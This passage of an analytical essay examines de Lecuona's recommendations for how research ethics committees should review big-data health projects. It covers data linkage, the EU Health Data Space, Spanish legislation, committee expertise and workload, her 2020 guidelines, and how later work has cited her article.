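De Lecuona wants committees to require that any linkage involving medical records take place inside the health institution. She also says projects should not outsource supercomputing or cloud services, and that public authorities should provide the necessary systems. Yet she expects projects to outsource many data processing activities, and tells committees to trace the contractors. A committee could reconcile these positions by making in-house computing the default and asking researchers to justify any exception.

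Keeping the work in-house reduces the number of copies and makes it easier to know who has seen the data. But data kept in a hospital is not necessarily secure, and a specialist provider may protect it better than a small hospital can.

Linking the data inside the hospital can expose more data. In the phone project, the hospital would have to reveal to the company who has lung disease in order to request its patients' weekly totals. If the company instead sends totals for all its local customers, the hospital receives data on thousands of people it has never treated.

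An independent body could match the two lists using codes that the hospital and the company calculate from phone numbers with a shared secret key. Without the key, the body could not recover the numbers. The key must stay secret because Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits and begin with 6 or 7, which leaves at most 200 million possibilities, few enough for a computer to try them all. The body would discard the unmatched totals and send the rest to the hospital. This arrangement breaks de Lecuona's rule but serves the rule's purpose better.

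The Health Data Space Regulation controls access to data but does not require all of it to stay in the hospital. Researchers will apply to a health data access body for a permit and work in a secure processing environment, a closed computer system that only the people named in the permit can enter. The system will log their activity and let them download only non-personal data, such as statistical results. They will receive pseudonymised records only if they justify why anonymised data would not be enough. A hospital that meets the conditions can become a "trusted health data holder" and provide the environment itself.

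Contractors may help run these systems, but they must generally store and process personal data in the EU or in a country whose data protection the European Commission has recognised as adequate. The research institution remains the controller for its analysis of the data, and the access body acts as its processor. The model therefore achieves most of what de Lecuona wanted from in-house computing, including traceability, without requiring every hospital to own a supercomputer.

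It is not yet in operation. The Regulation generally applies from 26 March 2027, but most of its rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029, and those for some categories of data from 26 March 2031.

Spain has not yet passed a national law to develop the system. In September 2026 the health ministry was finishing a draft Digital Health Law before putting it out to public consultation (Europa Press, *Sanidad ultima el anteproyecto de la Ley de Salud Digital*, 2026). An early election then interrupted the work. Marta Villanueva, director general of the private health care foundation IDIS, pointed out that the European framework existed but the national law was missing (El Español, *Marta Villanueva (IDIS) confía en que la Ley de Salud Digital*, 2026). In October the private health sector called for the bill to be revived (Redacción Médica, *La sanidad privada pide retomar la Ley de Salud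 Digital*, 2026).

In the private sector, IDIS had already completed its own data space for secondary use in July, ahead of the European rules on such use (Libertad Digital's *La Fundación IDIS lanza el Espacio de Datos de la Sanidad Privada*, 2026). Patients are asking to take part in designing the health data space (Redacción Médica's *De informado a activo*, 2026). Until the European rules take effect, committees will have to judge each project's computing arrangements for themselves.

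## What the committee itself needs, and how later work has cited the article

To judge a project's computing arrangements, a committee needs people who understand them and enough time to read the documents. De Lecuona doubts that committees have either. She calls for training, data scientists as members, a new arrangement for members' time, follow-up after approval and closer work with the institution's other departments. She warns that committees that keep applying old solutions to new problems could harm individuals and seriously damage trust in research.

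### Training and data scientists

De Lecuona wants committee members to share a language and working procedures so that they can quickly find the questions that are still open, but she doesn't expect every member to know everything. Data scientists would do the detailed technical work. She believes only they can spot the technical problems and tell the committee when an apparent ethical problem is really a technical one. In the phone project, for example, members might argue about whether a company may track patients every ten minutes. A data scientist could settle much of the argument by pointing out that weekly totals would answer the research question.

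Many problems are both technical and ethical, however. In *Considerations for ethics review of big data health research*, Ienca, Ferretti and colleagues (2018) searched five databases, found 1,093 publications and analysed 263. Technical challenges came up most often (125), ahead of ethical ones (81), and the two frequently appeared together. For instance, poor data security threatens privacy, and a biased dataset can lead to racial or gender discrimination. A data scientist who submits a separate technical report might not see what a bias means for patients, and the other members might not notice the bias. The expert should therefore join the committee's discussion, as de Lecuona recommended in the 2020 guidelines.

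Ienca and colleagues gave much the same advice as de Lecuona. They proposed courses in data science, bioinformatics and cybersecurity, and suggested that committees consider recruiting experts in those fields. The 263 works they reviewed all appeared before 18 September 2017, so her article could not have influenced them. But the agreement is mostly between people who write about committees. Only 13% of the works, or about 35, contained specific recommendations for committees, and only five of those used empirical methods such as surveys or focus groups. Ienca and colleagues did not assess the quality of the works, and they noted that the debate lacked the opinions of committee members, of which de Lecuona's article offers one. Neither she nor Ienca and colleagues tested whether a committee with a data scientist makes better decisions.

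The review also shows where de Lecuona's article added something. Privacy was by far the most discussed ethical issue (146), ahead of consent (49) and fairness (34). Ienca and colleagues found that authors had paid little attention to group harms or to the difference between academic and commercial uses of data. Covert discrimination and disguised commercial projects were two of de Lecuona's main concerns.

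Spanish law has since met part of her demand. The 17th additional provision requires health research committees to include a data protection officer or a GDPR expert. That person can say whether a hospital may lawfully share a file, but may not know whether the method used to pseudonymise it works.

Recruiting a data scientist is harder. A small hospital may not employ one, and a large hospital's data scientists may work on the projects that the committee reviews. In 2020 de Lecuona accepted advisers as an alternative to permanent members, but she also wanted an expert for each technology, from artificial intelligence to health apps and wearable devices. Few committees could recruit that many experts. Several committees could share advisers more cheaply, but if advisers see only the projects sent to them, committee members must recognise which projects need an adviser.

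### Time, workload and delay

De Lecuona wants an arrangement for committee members somewhere "between altruism and professionalisation", because studying an impact assessment takes a lot of time. She writes that haste and complexity encourage committees to approve projects after a superficial analysis. She does not say whether hospitals should pay members or release them from other duties.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a committee receives 60 projects a year that come with an impact assessment, and two members each spend four hours on every project, for a total of 480 hours. If each project lasts three years, about 180 are under way at any time, and two hours of follow-up a year on each adds another 360 hours. The total of 840 hours is about half a full-time job, not counting the review of clinical trials. Volunteers who also see patients are unlikely to have that much time, so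 a hospital that accepts de Lecuona's criteria must either pay for the work or expect less careful reviews.

De Lecuona was more explicit about money in 2020. In the guidelines, she told research centres to give committees enough staff and resources to assess projects properly and monitor them. In an article on the pandemic, *Aspectos éticos, legales y sociales del uso de la inteligencia artificial* (de Lecuona, 2020), she pointed out that committees' technical secretariats were short of staff even though research brings institutions considerable financial support. This is a fair argument for making the institutions pay.

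A thorough review also delays research. If a committee meets once a month and sends an application back with questions, the researchers lose about a month, and patients may wait longer for a useful result. De Lecuona recognises this harm, writing that it would be maleficent not to use personal data and new technologies for people's benefit, especially in a pandemic. Ienca and colleagues found no consensus on how strict committees should be, as some authors wanted a simpler review and others a more stringent one. A committee could limit the delay by sorting applications by risk. One member could check a study that uses only regional totals, which would leave the full committee and its data scientist more time for projects that link patient records with a company's data.

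### After approval

De Lecuona wants committees to monitor how researchers, sponsors and other parties use personal data, particularly parties whose main interest may not be research. Her reason is that a sponsor may find a new use for the data after the committee has approved the study. She suggests ad hoc groups that include lay people and receive reports on the project's progress.

In the phone project, such a group could ask who had opened the linked file, whether the company had used it to develop products and whether the hospital had deleted it on time. Lay members could judge whether these uses matched what patients had been told. They could not discover an unauthorised copy by themselves, so the hospital's information systems department would have to check the access records. De Lecuona doesn't explain who would appoint the groups or what they could do about a breach. A group will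 have little influence unless the committee can suspend its approval when the group reports a problem.

The 2020 guidelines don't include lay monitoring groups, but they do provide a firmer basis for follow-up. De Lecuona describes the impact assessment as "a living process" that the data controller must review periodically and update if the processing changes. A committee could make its approval conditional on receiving each new version.

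De Lecuona also wants committees to work more closely with the institution's legal services and with the people who run its information systems, research management and innovation. Lawyers can check the contract with a phone company, and the head of information systems can confirm that the hospital has the secure server described in the protocol. She considers the innovation department especially important for determining whether a doubtful proposal is research with a sound scientific basis.

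But an innovation department may itself want the project to go ahead. De Lecuona reports that many developers approach leading hospitals to get ethical backing for their algorithms, so a committee's approval can have commercial value. A department negotiating with the developer is not a neutral adviser, and the committee should ask it for facts but keep it out of the decision. In the guidelines, de Lecuona insisted that committees be independent of institutional interests and have rules for conflicts of interest, including those arising from friendship, kinship or hierarchy.

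### What changed in the 2020 guidelines

De Lecuona wrote the guidelines with contributions from more than thirty people, including doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and current or former committee members. She cites the 2018 article in them and repeats its central claim about consent and anonymity, but several of the recommendations are different.

| Subject | 2018 article | 2020 guidelines |
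|---|---|---|
| Anonymisation | Replace every reference to it | Avoid it as a general term; distinguish anonymised, coded and pseudonymised data |
| Data experts | Members of the committee | Members or advisers |
| Documents to request | Protocol and impact assessment | The same, plus a data management plan |
| Outside computing services | Do not outsource cloud services or supercomputing | Agree on protection by contract if the institution has no system of its own |
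| Innovation projects | Work more closely with the innovation department | Create separate innovation ethics committees |
| Public computing | The authorities should provide suitable systems | Build public European infrastructure |

The new rule on anonymisation is better than the old one. De Lecuona reports that researchers commonly promise patients anonymised data but describe processing that would only pseudonymise the data. Committees can correct this mistake by listing the categories on the application form. The guidelines are not fully consistent, because they also contain the statement that nobody can guarantee anonymity any longer. Even so, a committee can follow the new rule without mislabelling data that are anonymous in law.

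The data management plan describes how a project will obtain and process its data, what will happen to the data when the project ends, and how other researchers could find and reuse them. It fills a gap when a project doesn't need an impact assessment. But open science encourages researchers to share data, while data minimisation encourages them to collect and keep less, so a committee will have to decide which parts of a dataset researchers can publish without exposing anyone. De Lecuona repeats the Council of Europe's warning that people can use open data to infer information about individuals and groups.

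The provision for contracts with outside companies relaxes de Lecuona's earlier opposition to outsourcing, but not for every service. She gives the example of researchers who run surveys on free online platforms that make money from personal data. She considers this both a breach of scientific integrity and a legal problem, unless the researchers contract a service that protects privacy. A committee can easily check this without a data scientist.

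De Lecuona proposed the innovation ethics committees because existing committees had to review hospitals' innovation projects on top of ordinary research, without suitable guidelines. The new bodies would be fairly centralised, or a few existing committees could take on the role. Each would share a member with the research ethics committee. Centralisation would make good use of scarce experts, but it would give applicants a reason to call research "innovation" if they expected an easier review. A shared member might notice the mislabelling, and common criteria would remove much of the incentive.

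No committee has the power to create public European infrastructure. De Lecuona recommends it to legislators as a way to reduce Europe's dependence on American technology companies. A hospital without its own system will still depend on contracts until the secure environments of the European Health Data Space open.

### From big data to artificial intelligence

During the pandemic, committees received a large number of proposals for systems to predict and manage COVID-19. De Lecuona applied her 2018 argument to these proposals, warning again of data markets disguised as research and of consent based on a false promise of anonymity. She also described hackathons, in which outside programmers compete to develop algorithms, sometimes before a research project begins. If a committee asks for a full list of the people with access to patients' data, the organisers of a hackathon may not have one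 yet.

She was also concerned about secrecy in public projects. She criticised the Spanish government over Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app, which had serious security flaws. She said the government refused to release the contract file because publication might harm the commercial interests of Indra, the contractor. Committees therefore have reason to ask about contractors and transparency in publicly sponsored projects too.

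Artificial intelligence also creates problems that a committee would miss if it looked only at reidentification. De Lecuona discusses discrimination and "black boxes", systems whose workings people cannot follow. She writes that it is difficult to justify a result when nobody can explain part of the process, even if the system does more good than harm. Her best-known example of discrimination is a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned because it never ranked a woman first.

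A medical example better supports her case for including data scientists on committees. Chaux (2025), in *La caja de Pandora digital*, describes a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm widely used in the United States. It gave Black patients lower risk scores than white patients with the same medical needs, because it used past health care spending to measure need and the health system had spent less on Black patients. Neither pseudonymisation nor consent would have corrected this error, but a data scientist on the committee might have found it by asking how the algorithm measured need. Finding such errors is a stronger reason to recruit data scientists than their knowledge of reidentification, on which a committee can often take outside advice.

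For solutions, de Lecuona turns to Council of Europe guidelines, under which developers should assess the quality of their data, remove what is redundant and consider synthetic data, and people who use a system's recommendations should be free to reject them. Committees could usefully raise these points, but the guidelines were written mainly for governments, developers and those who process data. De Lecuona acknowledges that committees had few precedents for reviewing big data projects and that a theoretical framework for doing so had yet to be developed.

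### Citations and readership

De Lecuona built on the 2018 article in her article on the pandemic, citing it four times, but self-citations don't show whether it persuaded anyone else. Other authors have cited it in support of several different claims. García-León and colleagues, who assessed their own project in Andalusia, cited it on the risk of reidentification.

In *Big data en salud*, Cabezón Ruiz and Morilla Romero de la Osa (2021) examine thirteen European laws, policy documents and projects. They are concerned that the GDPR leaves countries to interpret when the public interest can justify using data without consent. They doubt that commercial use can meet this test, at least when it is the only or main purpose, and cite de Lecuona's article and one other source in support. Her article supports their suspicion of commercial motives but doesn't discuss the public interest exception,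 so the legal conclusion is their own.

Blázquez Ruiz (2022), in *Riesgos para la privacidad en la aplicación de la inteligencia artificial*, cites "Lecuona, 2018, p. 578" for the idea that ethics committees can promote a culture of respect for privacy. Both the page and the idea match the end of her article. He cites her 2020 article on the pandemic for the weaknesses of anonymisation.

Chaux also recommends technical experts, continuing training and supervision after approval, but de Lecuona is not among his 73 references, so the similar advice is not evidence of her influence. He does cite Ienca and colleagues, so his agreement with them is not independent support for their recommendations.

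By December 2024 the journal had counted 15,488 views of de Lecuona's article, 10,697 of the web version and 4,791 of the PDF. The busiest month was November 2018, when the printed issue appeared, with 1,196 views. The article still had about 150 views a month in 2024, which is steady interest for a three-page article in Spanish. But one person can account for several views, and the count does not show how many readers sat on committees.

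Neither views nor citations show that committees changed their practice. Their application forms, membership lists and the questions they send back to researchers would be better evidence. Two years after the article was published, de Lecuona wrote in the guidelines that committees had not yet adapted to the digital world and still lacked the right members and skills. Labelling also remained vague in some approved research, such as the 2023 COVID-19 study at La Fe hospital.
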